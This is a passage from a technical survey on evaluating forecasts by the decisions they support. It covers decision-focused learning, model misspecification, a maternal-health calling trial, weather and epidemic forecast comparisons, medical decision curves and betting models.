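Liu also points out that a change in the data can be large by statistical measures but irrelevant to the decision. If the cost of the variable route rose by 5 wherever $x$ is below 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions would be large, but the best rule would stay the same. A forecaster who missed this change would have a high excess log loss but cause no regret. Someone collecting more data for this decision should concentrate on values of $x$ near the switching point, because data with $x$ above 4 would mostly improve the fit rather than the decision.

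### Why decision cost is hard to train on

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter affects the loss, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. But tiny changes usually leave decision loss unchanged. If the least-squares line in the table is gradually lowered, the average regret stays at 0.4 until the line has dropped by 0.6, then falls to 0.2. It falls to zero when the drop reaches 2.2. At 3.8 it rises to 1.4, because the driver now takes the variable route even when it costs 10. Between these jumps the gradient of the regret is zero, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

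Training can also be slow, because each step requires solving an optimization problem for every case in the batch.

One remedy is a surrogate loss, a smoother function that tends to fall as decisions improve. Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed one called SPO+, which is convex and never lower than the decision loss. With two routes, one of them at a known price, it has a simple form. Let $d$ be the true cost of the variable route minus that of the fixed one, and let $\hat d$ be the predicted difference. Then

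$$\text{SPO+}=\max\big(0,\ |d|-2s\hat d\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 if $d$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. When $x$ is 2, the true difference is −1 and the least-squares line predicts 0.6, so SPO+ is 2.2. Lowering the prediction by 0.1 reduces it to 2.0 even though the driver still takes the wrong route, and gradient descent can follow that slope until the decision changes. SPO+ reaches zero when the predicted difference has the right sign and is at least half as large as the true one. The decision-focused line in the table meets this condition in all five cases.

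Other methods smooth the optimization step by adding a penalty or random noise, so that the decision shifts gradually as the prediction changes. Some researchers train a second model to approximate the decision loss, or train a network to output decisions directly. *Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) compared eleven methods on seven problems, and no method was best on all of them.

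Developers can also combine the two losses. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) examines why adding them can fail. In a task of dividing an advertising budget among websites, the gradients of the two losses usually pointed in conflicting directions. The prediction gradient was typically 10 to 1,000 times as long as the decision gradient, so it would dominate a plain sum.

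Their method rescales both gradients to length 1 and moves the parameters in the direction halfway between them. The step length is the geometric mean of the gradients' original lengths. In a second version, the weight on the prediction gradient fades around the fiftieth pass through the data, after which training follows the decision loss.

Jeon and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of problem. In the knapsack problems, the task is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit, and the model predicts the items' values. In the advertising problem, the task is to reach as many users as possible who will click at least once. A harder version adds 500 fake targets with random click rates. In the portfolio problem, the model predicts share returns. The table gives regret over ten runs, with standard errors, on a scale where 0 is the best possible decision and 1 is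 a deliberately bad one.

| Problem | Prediction error only | Decision loss only | Best fixed mixture | Halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 ± 0.318 | 0.190 ± 0.301 | 0.063 ± 0.039 | 0.066 ± 0.047 |
| Knapsack, unequal weights | 0.360 ± 0.265 | 0.330 ± 0.262 | 0.219 ± 0.121 | 0.201 ± 0.128 |
| Advertising | 0.425 ± 0.236 | 0.163 ± 0.163 | 0.168 ± 0.186 | 0.102 ± 0.073 |
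| Advertising, fake targets | 0.577 ± 0.044 | 0.387 ± 0.136 | 0.338 ± 0.135 | 0.278 ± 0.071 |
| Portfolio | 0.515 ± 0.012 | 0.517 ± 0.017 | 0.509 ± 0.012 | 0.504 ± 0.011 |

The averages favor using both losses, but the runs varied a lot. The only difference within a row that exceeds two standard errors is the halfway direction's advantage over prediction error alone when there are fake targets. Jeon and colleagues write that prediction-only training beat decision-only training on portfolios, but the gap of 0.002 is well within the error.

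### When each kind of training wins

A stock-ordering problem shows why neither kind of training is always better. Suppose each unsold unit costs a shopkeeper 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs her 9. Her best order is then the 90th percentile of demand. She models demand as exponential with mean $\theta$, which puts the 90th percentile at $2.30\,\theta$.

Suppose demand is actually spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the model is misspecified. Log loss is lowest at $\theta=1$, the true average, so with two-stage training she orders 2.30, more than she could ever sell. Decision-focused learning chooses $\theta=0.78$, which gives the best possible order of 1.8. Her average cost is 0.90 instead of 1.30, although the model's log loss is 0.033 higher. More data would not remove this difference in cost, because the two-stage estimate would only get closer to $\theta=1$.

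Now suppose demand really is exponential, with an average of 1. Both methods approach the right order quantity as the number of past observations $n$ grows, but the average regret is about $2.65/n$ with two-stage training and $4.5/n$ with decision-focused learning. Two-stage training has lower regret because it uses every observation to estimate the average, while decision-focused learning in effect orders the 90th percentile of past demand, which is a noisier estimate of the right quantity.

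Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, proved that both results hold for a broad class of smooth, nonlinear problems. They fitted the two-stage model by maximum likelihood, which is the same as minimizing log loss. If the model is well specified and data are ample, two-stage training is better across the whole distribution of regret, meaning that its regret is no more likely to exceed any given level. Near the best decision, regret grows with the square of the estimation error, and no standard estimator has a smaller variance in large samples than maximum likelihood.

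If the model is misspecified, regret generally no longer shrinks to zero, and it settles at a level at least as high for two-stage training as for decision-focused learning. The 2023 paper also covers a method with no model, which picks the decision that would have had the lowest cost on past data. Of the three methods, it does worst when the model used by the other two is well specified and best when that model is misspecified. It is hard to use when decisions depend on features, because it can memorize the best decision for each past case. Simulated stock-ordering and portfolio problems gave the same rankings in large samples and similar trends in smaller ones.

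Two-stage training can have a larger advantage when costs are linear, as in the route problem. Elmachtoub and colleagues report that Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) showed that its regret can shrink much faster than that of decision-focused learning if the model is well specified. A small prediction error changes the driver's choice only when two routes have nearly equal costs, and then the wrong choice is only slightly worse. If near ties are rare, regret therefore falls much faster than prediction error.

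Real models are almost never exactly right, and the 2023 theorems imply that, with unlimited data, even the slightest misspecification reverses the ranking. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual change instead. It splits regret into a constant part, a part that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and a part that shrinks like $1/n$. On the first two parts, decision-focused learning is at least as good as training on prediction error, whatever the model.

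The shopkeeper's problem shows where the $1/\sqrt n$ part comes from. When demand never exceeds 2, each unit she orders beyond that costs her 1, so any sampling error in the two-stage order of 2.30 changes her cost by the same amount. With 100 observations, these costs have a standard deviation of about 0.13. The decision-focused order lies at the bottom of the cost curve, where small errors barely change the cost, and its average cost is only about 0.01 above the minimum.

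Two-stage training can be better on the $1/n$ part if the model is nearly right. Elmachtoub and colleagues describe this advantage as relatively minor, and it consists mainly of a lower chance of very large regrets. In the exponential example, the advantage is about $1.85/n$. If demand were nearly exponential, and misspecification added only 0.001 to the cost of the two-stage order, two-stage training would remain better until the shopkeeper had about 1,850 observations.

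*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) directly compares the size of the misspecification with the sampling error. The table gives the paper's rankings for large samples.

| Misspecification relative to sampling error | Two-stage training | Decision-focused learning | Past costs only, no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
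| Similar | Most bias, least variance | Middle on both | Least bias, most variance |
| Larger | Highest regret | Middle | Lowest regret |

When the two are similar in size, any of the methods can perform best, depending on how the model is wrong. Lan and colleagues show that an error is almost harmless if it resembles a small change in the model's parameters, because fitting the parameters corrects for most of it.

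Earlier simulations fit this theory. Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on shortest-path and portfolio problems and found that it helped most when the model was misspecified.

### A calling program for mothers in India

The strongest evidence from outside simulations comes from SAHELI, a system that chose which mothers health workers should call. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-year project, a partnership with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends automated voice messages with health advice to pregnant women and new mothers. About 22% of the women drop out within three months. A live call can bring a mother back, but there are far too few health workers to call everyone.

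The system counts a mother as engaged in a given week if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and as not engaged otherwise. A neural network uses details such as her age, education and income to predict how likely she is to move between these states with and without a call. The system uses these probabilities to calculate her Whittle index, a standard measure of the long-run value of a call. Health workers call the mothers with the highest indices.

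The team trained the same network both ways. The two-stage version minimized log loss on mothers' past movements between the two states. The decision-focused version maximized an estimate, based on past records, of the engagement the resulting calls would produce. Training it required a version of the index that changes smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients could pass through it.

The researchers then randomly assigned 9,000 mothers to three equal groups. One group received no live calls. In each of the other two, health workers called 300 mothers a week for six weeks, using the two-stage network for one group and the decision-focused network for the other. The outcome was the cumulative drop in engagement, the sum of each week's shortfall from the starting level.

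| Group | Engagement drops prevented | Reduction compared with no calls |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage training | 181 | 10% |
| Decision-focused learning | 560 | 31% |

With the same network design and the same number of calls, decision-focused learning prevented about three times as many drops as training on prediction error. A likely reason is that the value of a call depends on the difference it makes, while log loss counts every week equally, and most weeks pass without a call. A network can therefore be wrong about the effect of calls with only a small increase in log loss.

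The size of the advantage is uncertain. Verma and colleagues report no significance test comparing the two networks. In an earlier pilot with 23,003 mothers, a two-stage system reduced engagement drops by 32% compared with no calls (p = 0.044), about as much as decision-focused learning did in the later trial. The effect of two-stage training therefore varied greatly between the two studies.

A later study of 34,453 mothers compared the health behavior of those the decision-focused system had selected for calls with that of similar mothers in a control group whom it would have selected. The mothers selected for calls were more likely to say they were still taking calcium after the birth, with average scores of 0.306 against 0.244 (p = 0.041). The difference for iron was smaller and less certain (p = 0.098). This is evidence that the calls helped, but the study had no two-stage group, so it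 doesn't compare the training methods.

### Planning with a learned model

SAHELI's network predicts how a situation will change under each possible action, and an algorithm uses those predictions to plan. Model-based reinforcement learning works the same way. An agent, such as a program that controls a robot, learns a model of its environment from experience and chooses actions that the model predicts will earn the most reward. Developers commonly train the model to predict the next state, using log loss or squared error.

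Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the resulting problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In their simulated control tasks, models that predicted the next step better did not always lead to better control. They also altered a model so that its predictions stayed about as good while the agent's reward fell sharply.

Planning makes this worse because the agent looks for actions with high predicted rewards, and some of those predictions are high only by mistake, as in the optimizer's curse. Suppose a robot's model gives a 1% chance of falling on a shortcut where the true chance is 50%. If the shortcut makes up one in a thousand training cases, this error adds only 0.0016 to the average log loss, but a robot that plans with the model may take the shortcut every time. The regret bound from excess log loss doesn't cover this behavior, because it holds on average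 over the cases used to measure the excess, where the shortcut is rare.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can plan just as well with a wrong model if the model gives the same values as the true environment for the policies and value functions the agent considers. As these policies and functions become more varied, fewer models meet this condition, until only the true one remains. Similarly, a forecaster with many users needs to distinguish more cases than any one user does. DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and Atari games, uses a model of this kind. It is trained to predict rewards, values and moves, without having to reconstruct the board or screen.

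Training on value has run into the same difficulties as decision-focused learning. In *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022) noted that earlier losses of this type tended to do worse than maximum likelihood. Their own version improved results when the model was small or the agent's observations included irrelevant details, conditions in which predicting some things more accurately means predicting others less accurately.

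Training on prediction error can work very well with large, flexible models. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that used the same settings for more than 150 tasks. Its performance depended more on learning to reconstruct its observations than on learning from rewards and values. Observations provide a detailed training signal at every step, while rewards can be rare.

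## Field comparisons in weather, epidemics and medicine

In theory, a forecaster with a better log loss or Brier score can still lead a user to worse decisions. Researchers in meteorology, epidemiology and medicine have studied how often this happens with real forecasts, and how much it matters, by scoring forecasts in the usual way and then calculating what a user would have lost by following them.

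### Frost, heat and wind power

*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) compares two systems' forecasts of European weather in 2021, made up to 15 days ahead. The European weather centre's IFS ENS simulates the physics of the atmosphere 50 times from slightly different starting points. ArchesWeatherGen, an AI model trained on records of past weather, also generates 50 possible outcomes.

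In the frost task, a grower decides whether to protect plants that die at some temperature between −4 and 4°C and are safe 3 degrees above it. Given a cost ratio $r$, losing unprotected plants costs $10r$, and protecting plants that were safe anyway costs $10(1-r)$. Costs change steadily between the lethal and safe temperatures. The simulated grower chooses the action with the lower average cost over the 50 outcomes.

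Suppose the plants die at 0°C, $r$ is 0.6, and half the outcomes are below 0°C and half above 3°C. Leaving the plants uncovered would cost 3 on average and protecting them would cost 2, so she protects them. When no outcomes fall between 0°C and 3°C, this is a cost-loss decision with a probability threshold of $1-r$, here 40%.

The heat task has the same form, with critical temperatures from 30 to 38°C. In the wind task, an operator promises one of ten levels of output or switches the turbines off, and pays a penalty for any shortfall.

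The AI model and the physics-based model had similar continuous ranked probability scores. The table compares the costs of acting on each model's forecasts.

| Task | Ranked probability score | Cost with the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Frost, 15 days ahead | Almost equal | Up to 15% lower for hardy plants, up to 11% higher for sensitive ones |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | Similar | Up to 9% lower at high critical temperatures |
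| Wind power, 1 day ahead | Physics-based model slightly better | Slightly lower |

The better system for a grower could therefore depend on a few degrees' difference in what the plants could survive. Raeth and Ludwig looked for a general warm or cold bias that might explain this and found none at the lead times with the largest differences. In the wind task the differences were small. Their explanation is that the operator's decision, like the statistical score, depends on the whole range of wind speeds.

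The percentages are the largest differences among many combinations of critical temperature and cost ratio, so most growers would have seen smaller ones. Raeth and Ludwig also checked the two systems against different records of the actual weather. They used the European centre's own analysis for the physics-based system and a historical dataset, ERA5, for the AI model, so part of the difference in cost may come from the records.

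Their main measure is the cost gap, the difference between the cost a user expects and the cost she incurs. On this measure, the AI model's frost results ranged from 19% better to 15% worse. But they average the absolute gaps of individual forecasts, which can reward overconfidence. Suppose $r$ is 0.6 and the true chance of a killing frost is 20%, too low to justify protection. With a forecast of 20%, the grower expects a cost of 1.2, but the actual cost is either 6 or 0, so the average gap is 1.92. A forecast of 0% leads to the same decision, but its average gap is only 1.2. Measuring only the costs that users incur avoids this flaw, and the frost rankings reverse on that measure too.

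Whether an ensemble is worth more than a single forecast can also depend on the user's threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares the two for predicting unusually strong winds one day ahead. At the most favorable threshold, the ensemble provided 34% of the savings of a perfect forecast, against 23% for the single forecast. The ensemble had value for thresholds between 4% and 25%, and the single forecast for thresholds between 8% and 28%. Someone with a threshold of 27% would therefore have benefited only from the single forecast. For forecasts a week or more ahead, neither had any value.

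*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that two versions of squared error can rank AI and physics-based models in opposite orders on extreme weather. The AI models do badly on a version that counts hits and misses but ignores false alarms. On another version, the physics-based model does considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimize squared or absolute error, which encourages forecasts near the middle of the range, so these models predict extremes less often. Someone who can tolerate false alarms but not misses might reasonably prefer the physics-based model.

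### Dividing scarce hospital supplies

During an epidemic, officials may have to divide a fixed supply of ventilators or oxygen among many places. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, built a score around this decision. A planner has $K$ units and a forecast distribution of need for each place. She minimizes the expected unmet need by making the chance of running short the same everywhere. If one place were more likely to run short than another, moving a unit to it from the other would reduce the expected shortage.

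In their example, the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with averages of 1 and 4, and the planner has 10 units. She sends 2 units to one place and 8 to the other, which leaves each with a 13.5% chance of running short. The needs turn out to be 1 and 10, so 2 units of need go unmet. Since total need was 11, even perfect foresight would have left 1 unit unmet. The allocation score counts only the avoidable part, which is 1. In general, if place $i$ receives $x_i$ units and needs $y_i$, the score is

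$$\sum_i\max(0,\,y_i-x_i)-\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i y_i-K\Big).$$

Doubling both forecasts would have lowered the total log loss from 4.89 to 4.52, but the planner would have divided the 10 units in the same way and the allocation score would still be 1. This decision depends on the relative need between places, which a forecaster can get right while being wrong about the overall level.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of hospital admissions from many teams. They used two-week-ahead forecasts for the 50 states and Washington DC during the Omicron wave of 2021–22, and assumed that 15,000 units were available nationwide. For comparison, they used the weighted interval score, a standard measure for such forecasts that approximates the continuous ranked probability score. It penalizes wide prediction intervals and outcomes that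 fall outside them.

The table gives results for January 3, 2022, near the peak of the wave, and average ranks over 13 weeks. A rank of 1 is best.

| Forecaster | Avoidable unmet need, January 3 | Rank by unmet need | Rank by interval score | 13-week rank by unmet need | 13-week rank by interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVIDhub ensemble | 873 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
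| USC-SI kJalpha | 995 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| JHUAPL-Gecko | 1,034 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| MUNI-ARIMA | 1,084 | 5 | 7= | 7 | 8 |
| COVIDhub trained ensemble | 1,089 | 6 | 7= | 2 | 4 |
| COVIDhub baseline | 1,175 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 1,540 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| UVA-Ensemble | 2,469 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

In the peak week, the two scores ranked the forecasters in the same order in 30 of the 45 pairs. JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best interval score, but a planner who relied on it would have left twice as much avoidable need as one who relied on CU-select. JHUAPL-Bucky's forecasts were closer to actual admissions in many states, but a planner using them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low overall but captured the proportions between states better.

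Over 13 weeks, the two scores agreed much more often, in 30 of 36 pairs. The same four forecasters did best on both.

Dividing the supply in proportion to population, which requires no forecast, left an average of 464 units of avoidable need over the 13 weeks. Only the COVIDhub ensemble did better, with 389. The interval score cannot be used for this comparison, because the population rule makes no forecasts to score.

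The choice of forecaster mattered most when total need was close to 15,000. In early December and late February there was enough for everyone, and avoidable need averaged below 100 across forecasters.

Gerding and colleagues describe their analysis as synthetic. It assumes that every admission requires one unit, and it doesn't correspond to any actual division of supplies. Teams submitted only 23 points of each distribution, so the researchers filled in the rest, and teams might have submitted different forecasts if they had known about the score. The method also excludes vaccines, which would change how many people fall ill.

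### Net benefit and decision curves

In medicine, the usual decision is whether to treat or investigate a particular patient. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed judging a risk model by the consequences of such decisions, using only the patient data already collected to test the model. Their measure, net benefit, takes the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts those it selects needlessly, weighted by the odds at the decision threshold $c$:

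$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{n}-\frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the weight using prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade cancer has a threshold of 10%. The odds are 1 to 9, so the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

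In their example, 10% of men with a raised blood marker have high-grade cancer. A further test detects 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. The results for 1,000 men are as follows.

| Strategy | Cancers found | Needless biopsies | Net benefit, threshold 10% | Net benefit, threshold 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy everyone | 100 | 900 | 0 | 0.053 |
| Biopsy after a positive test | 40 | 90 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
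| Biopsy no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a 10% threshold, the 90 needless biopsies offset 10 of the cancers found, so the net benefit is equivalent to finding 30 cancers with no needless biopsies. At a 5% threshold, missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and the best strategy is to biopsy everyone without testing. The best strategy changes at a threshold of about 7%.

A decision curve plots each model's net benefit against the threshold, along with lines for treating everyone and treating no one. It contains the same information as the Murphy diagram described earlier, because net benefit equals the base rate minus $S_c/(1-c)$, where $S_c$ is the average loss of a user with threshold $c$. Models therefore rank in the same order on both diagrams at any threshold. Doctors need to look only at the thresholds that a reasonable patient might have.

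### Where the Brier score picks the less useful test

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, considered a condition that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed but easy to cure if caught early. Doctors can use either a sensitive test that catches nearly every case or a specific test that rarely flags a healthy patient. The table adds log loss to their results. Both scores use the true chance of disease after each test result as the forecast, so both tests are perfectly calibrated.

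| | Sensitive test | Specific test |
|---|---|---|
| Cases detected | 95% | 50% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 50% | 5% |
| Chance of disease after a positive result | 32% | 71% |
| Chance of disease after a negative result | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Brier score | 0.139 | 0.117 |
| Log loss | 0.418 | 0.393 |
| Net benefit, threshold 5% | 0.169 | 0.098 |
| Net benefit, threshold 10% | 0.146 | 0.096 |
| Net benefit, threshold 20% | 0.090 | 0.090 |

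The specific test has the better Brier score and log loss, but the sensitive test has the higher net benefit at the low thresholds that suit such a disease.

These figures exaggerate the difference, because they assume that doctors treat only patients who test positive. After a negative result on the specific test, the chance of disease is still 11.6%, so a doctor with a 5% threshold should treat those patients too. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 0.158, which is much closer to the sensitive test's 0.169 but still below it.

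The sensitive test is more useful for doctors with thresholds between 2.4% and 20%, and the specific test is more useful for those with thresholds between 20% and 71%. The specific test gets the better Brier score because the score weights all thresholds equally and the second range is wider. That ranking is right for doctors whose thresholds fall in the second range.

Assel and colleagues also took one risk model and shifted its predictions up or down. At a 5% threshold, the Brier score and net benefit both rank the calibrated version best of the four and the version that severely underestimates risk worst, but they rank the middle two in opposite orders. The version that moderately underestimates risk has a better Brier score than the one that overestimates it, 0.154 against 0.171, but a lower net benefit, 0.148 against 0.158, because it leaves more sick patients untreated.

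The problem also arises with published tests. Assel and colleagues cite a comparison of rules for diagnosing Zika. One rule caught 81% of cases and cleared 58% of uninfected patients, but it had a much worse Brier score than a rule that caught 29% and cleared 97%. Assel and Vickers (2025) found in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* that the F score, a popular measure in machine learning, similarly favors highly specific tests.

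Assel and colleagues use the Brier score themselves in the early stages of building a model, but they object to using it to decide which test doctors should adopt. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, similarly recommends reporting it alongside measures of calibration and clinical usefulness.

### When a model is worse than no model

Doctors can always ignore a risk model and treat everyone or no one. In *Calibration of risk prediction models*, Van Calster and Vickers (2015) call a model harmful if its net benefit is lower than that of either default. They simulated 500,000 patients for each combination of event rate and model accuracy, then distorted the correct risks in four ways.

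| Error in the predicted risks | Threshold below the event rate | Threshold above the event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Can be worse than treating everyone | Less useful, but not harmful |
| Too high | Less useful, but not harmful | Can be worse than treating no one |
| Too extreme | Can be worse than treating everyone | Can be worse than treating no one |
| Too close to the event rate | Less useful, but not harmful | Less useful, but not harmful |

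When the threshold is below the event rate, the better default is to treat everyone. A model can do worse than this only if it underestimates the risk of patients who should be treated. Suppose the event rate is 20%, the threshold is 10%, and a group of patients with a true risk of 15% receive predictions of 5%. They go untreated, although treatment would have been worthwhile. When the threshold is above the event rate, overestimating risk can lead to treating patients who should not be treated.

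Predictions that are too moderate do less harm. If a model that makes them puts a patient's risk below a low treatment threshold, the true risk is generally even lower, so leaving that patient untreated is right. Miscalibration also did less harm when the model separated high-risk from low-risk patients well, or when the threshold was close to the event rate.

Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in real patients. After chemotherapy for testicular cancer, surgeons often remove lymph nodes that may contain only benign tissue. A model built on data from 150 Norwegian patients to predict benign tissue gave risks that were too extreme for 315 patients in Indiana. Using the model was worse than assuming benign tissue in everyone for thresholds up to 15%, and worse than assuming it in no one for thresholds between 65% and 90%. Recalibration removed the harm. However, the researchers recalibrated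 and tested the model on the same 315 patients, which makes the correction look better than it would on new patients.

A British version of the Framingham score, which predicts heart disease and stroke, overestimated ten-year risk. The actual rates were 6.6% in women and 8.7% in men. The score was harmful at thresholds of around 20% or more, but at lower thresholds the overestimation did not make it worse than the defaults.

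Better separation of patients does not always make up for poor calibration. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) discusses two models for predicting prostate cancer. The Sunnybrook model separated patients better, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.67 against 0.61 for the other model, but it was miscalibrated. Neither model was more useful than biopsying every man with a raised blood marker unless the risk threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high before having a biopsy.

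Calibration prevents a model's decisions from being worse than treating everyone or treating no one, as Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg argue in *A Calibration Hierarchy for Risk Models* (2015). This is the medical counterpart of zero swap regret, since both alternatives are fixed rules for replacing the model's decisions.

### Simulated users and real decisions

These comparisons assume that growers, planners and doctors follow the forecast exactly and know their own costs. Raeth and Ludwig could find no published cost functions for weather decisions, so they made up plausible ones. In practice, doctors combine a model's prediction with their own judgment, and officials dividing ventilators also have to consider fairness. The studies therefore show that the forecaster with the best score may not be the best one for a given decision, but not that anyone made worse decisions by relying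 on the score.

Testing that would require giving different forecasts to different users and comparing the results. The SAHELI trial in India came close, because health workers called the mothers each network selected. Vickers and colleagues say similar studies of how a model affects patients are sometimes worthwhile.

Rankings based on a single decision can also be unreliable in small samples. Vickers and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example of a nearly calibrated cancer model tested on 600 men. At a 10% threshold, the model's net benefit is 0.167, against 0.157 for biopsying everyone. This difference is equivalent to sparing 9 in every 100 men a biopsy, but it is not statistically significant (p = 0.058). At a 5% threshold, even a study of 250,000 men would have little chance of finding a significant difference. Vickers and colleagues argue that doctors should use the model anyway,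 because they have to choose something and the model has the higher expected benefit.

Two competing models usually differ less from each other in net benefit than either does from biopsying everyone. At a 10% threshold, a study would need 10,000 to 12,000 men to detect a difference half as large. In a study of a few hundred patients, the model with the higher measured net benefit could easily be the less useful one.

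## Records of human betting and trading

Gamblers and traders risk real money on forecasts, so their records show how much they made or lost by doing so. Profits also depend on stakes, prices and luck, which makes it hard to tell from profits alone who forecasts best.

### What a model adds to the public odds

William Benter, who has one of the most successful betting records, began using a computer model to bet on Hong Kong horse races in the mid-1980s. He and his partner had lost $120,000 by the end of their first season, in the summer of 1986. In a 1994 account of his method, Benter reported significant profits over five years of betting, and he later conceded that his operations had probably made close to a billion dollars overall.

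Benter's model estimated each horse's chance of winning from facts about the horse, the jockey and the race. He then combined these estimates with the public's. If the model gives horse $i$ a probability $f_i$ and the public's bets imply a probability $\pi_i$, the combined probability is

$$c_i=\frac{f_i^{\alpha}\,\pi_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j f_j^{\alpha}\,\pi_j^{\beta}},$$

where the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the ones that minimize log loss on past races. Benter judged a model by how much the combination improved on the public odds alone. At fair prices, that improvement in log loss would be the growth rate of a Kelly bettor's wealth.

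A model can do well on this test even if its own log loss is worse than the public's. Suppose the public made the same forecasts as Forecaster A in the orchard example, with a log loss of 0.398. A model that made B's forecasts would have a higher log loss, 0.495, but someone who had both sets of forecasts could tell all three kinds of night apart and reach a log loss of 0.366. A model that copied A would have a lower log loss than B but add no information to the public's forecasts.

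Data Golf, a golf forecasting site, says in its betting blog that it initially had doubts about including the public odds, because it thought they could never turn a bet with a positive expected profit under the model into a losing one. This is true of a simple blend at fair prices, but not when the track takes a share. Suppose the public gives a horse a 30% chance in a two-horse race, and the track keeps 20% of the money, so that a bet paying $1 costs 37.5 cents. If the model gives the horse a 50% chance, the bet's expected profit under the model is 33%. But if the weights estimated from past races are 0.2 for the model and 0.8 for the public, the combined probability is 34%, and the bet loses 10% on average.

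In 1986, Ruth Bolton and Randall Chapman fitted a racing model to 200 races. In *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track*, they tested betting strategies on races held out from the fitting and found one promising strategy, which excluded long shots. Small errors in estimated probability matter most for long shots. If a horse has a 1% chance of winning and the model estimates 2%, a bet at fair odds appears to double the gambler's money on average, when it actually breaks even. Two hundred races are too few to establish that a strategy is profitable, but Benter's record is long enough that luck is an unlikely explanation for his profits.

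### Profiting from a less accurate model

Benter moved his model's probabilities toward the public odds, while Hubáček and Šír (2020), in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model*, trained their model to move its probabilities away from the bookmaker's. They reasoned that a bettor with flat stakes only has to be on the correct side of the price, and that a less accurate model can do this if its errors differ from the bookmaker's.

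In their example, two teams are equally likely to win, but the bookmaker gives the home team a 30% chance and the bettor gives it 70%. The two estimates are equally wrong, yet a flat bet on the home team makes an average profit of 67%. If she bets the full Kelly stake, her wealth doesn't grow in the long run, because a win multiplies it by 7/3 and a loss by 3/7. If she bets half that stake, her log wealth grows by an average of 0.087 per bet. This is the highest rate possible here, because half her Kelly stake is the full Kelly stake for someone who believes the true probability of 50%.

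To put this into practice, Hubáček and Šír trained a neural network to predict NBA basketball games from basic player statistics. Their loss for one game was

$$(q-y)^2-\gamma(q-m)^2,$$

where $m$ is the bookmaker's probability. When $\gamma$ is zero this is the Brier score, and higher values penalize agreement with the bookmaker. If the network knew the true probability $p$, the expected loss would be lowest at

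$$q=m+\frac{p-m}{1-\gamma},$$

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. It would exaggerate its disagreements with the bookmaker but stay on the same side of the price, so a flat bettor would make the same bets. The extra term can improve flat bets only because the network is imperfect and has to fit some things at the expense of others.

They tested it on 9,093 games from the 2006 to 2014 seasons, training only on earlier seasons each time. One betting strategy used flat stakes, and the other chose stakes to maximize expected profit relative to its variability. The table gives average results for networks that did not see the bookmaker's odds.

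| $\gamma$ | Winners predicted | Profit, flat stakes | Profit, variable stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.6% | −5.1% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 67.5% | −3.3% | 1.1% |
| 0.4 | 67.2% | −1.7% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 66.2% | −0.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | −0.4% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 61.3% | −2.6% | −1.9% |

The bookmakers' favorites won about 69% of the time, so the networks were less accurate than the bookmakers throughout. Making the networks less accurate still raised profits, up to a point. Results collapsed when $\gamma$ reached 1. The squared terms in $q$ then cancel, leaving a loss that is linear in $q$ and pushes every forecast toward 0% or 100%.

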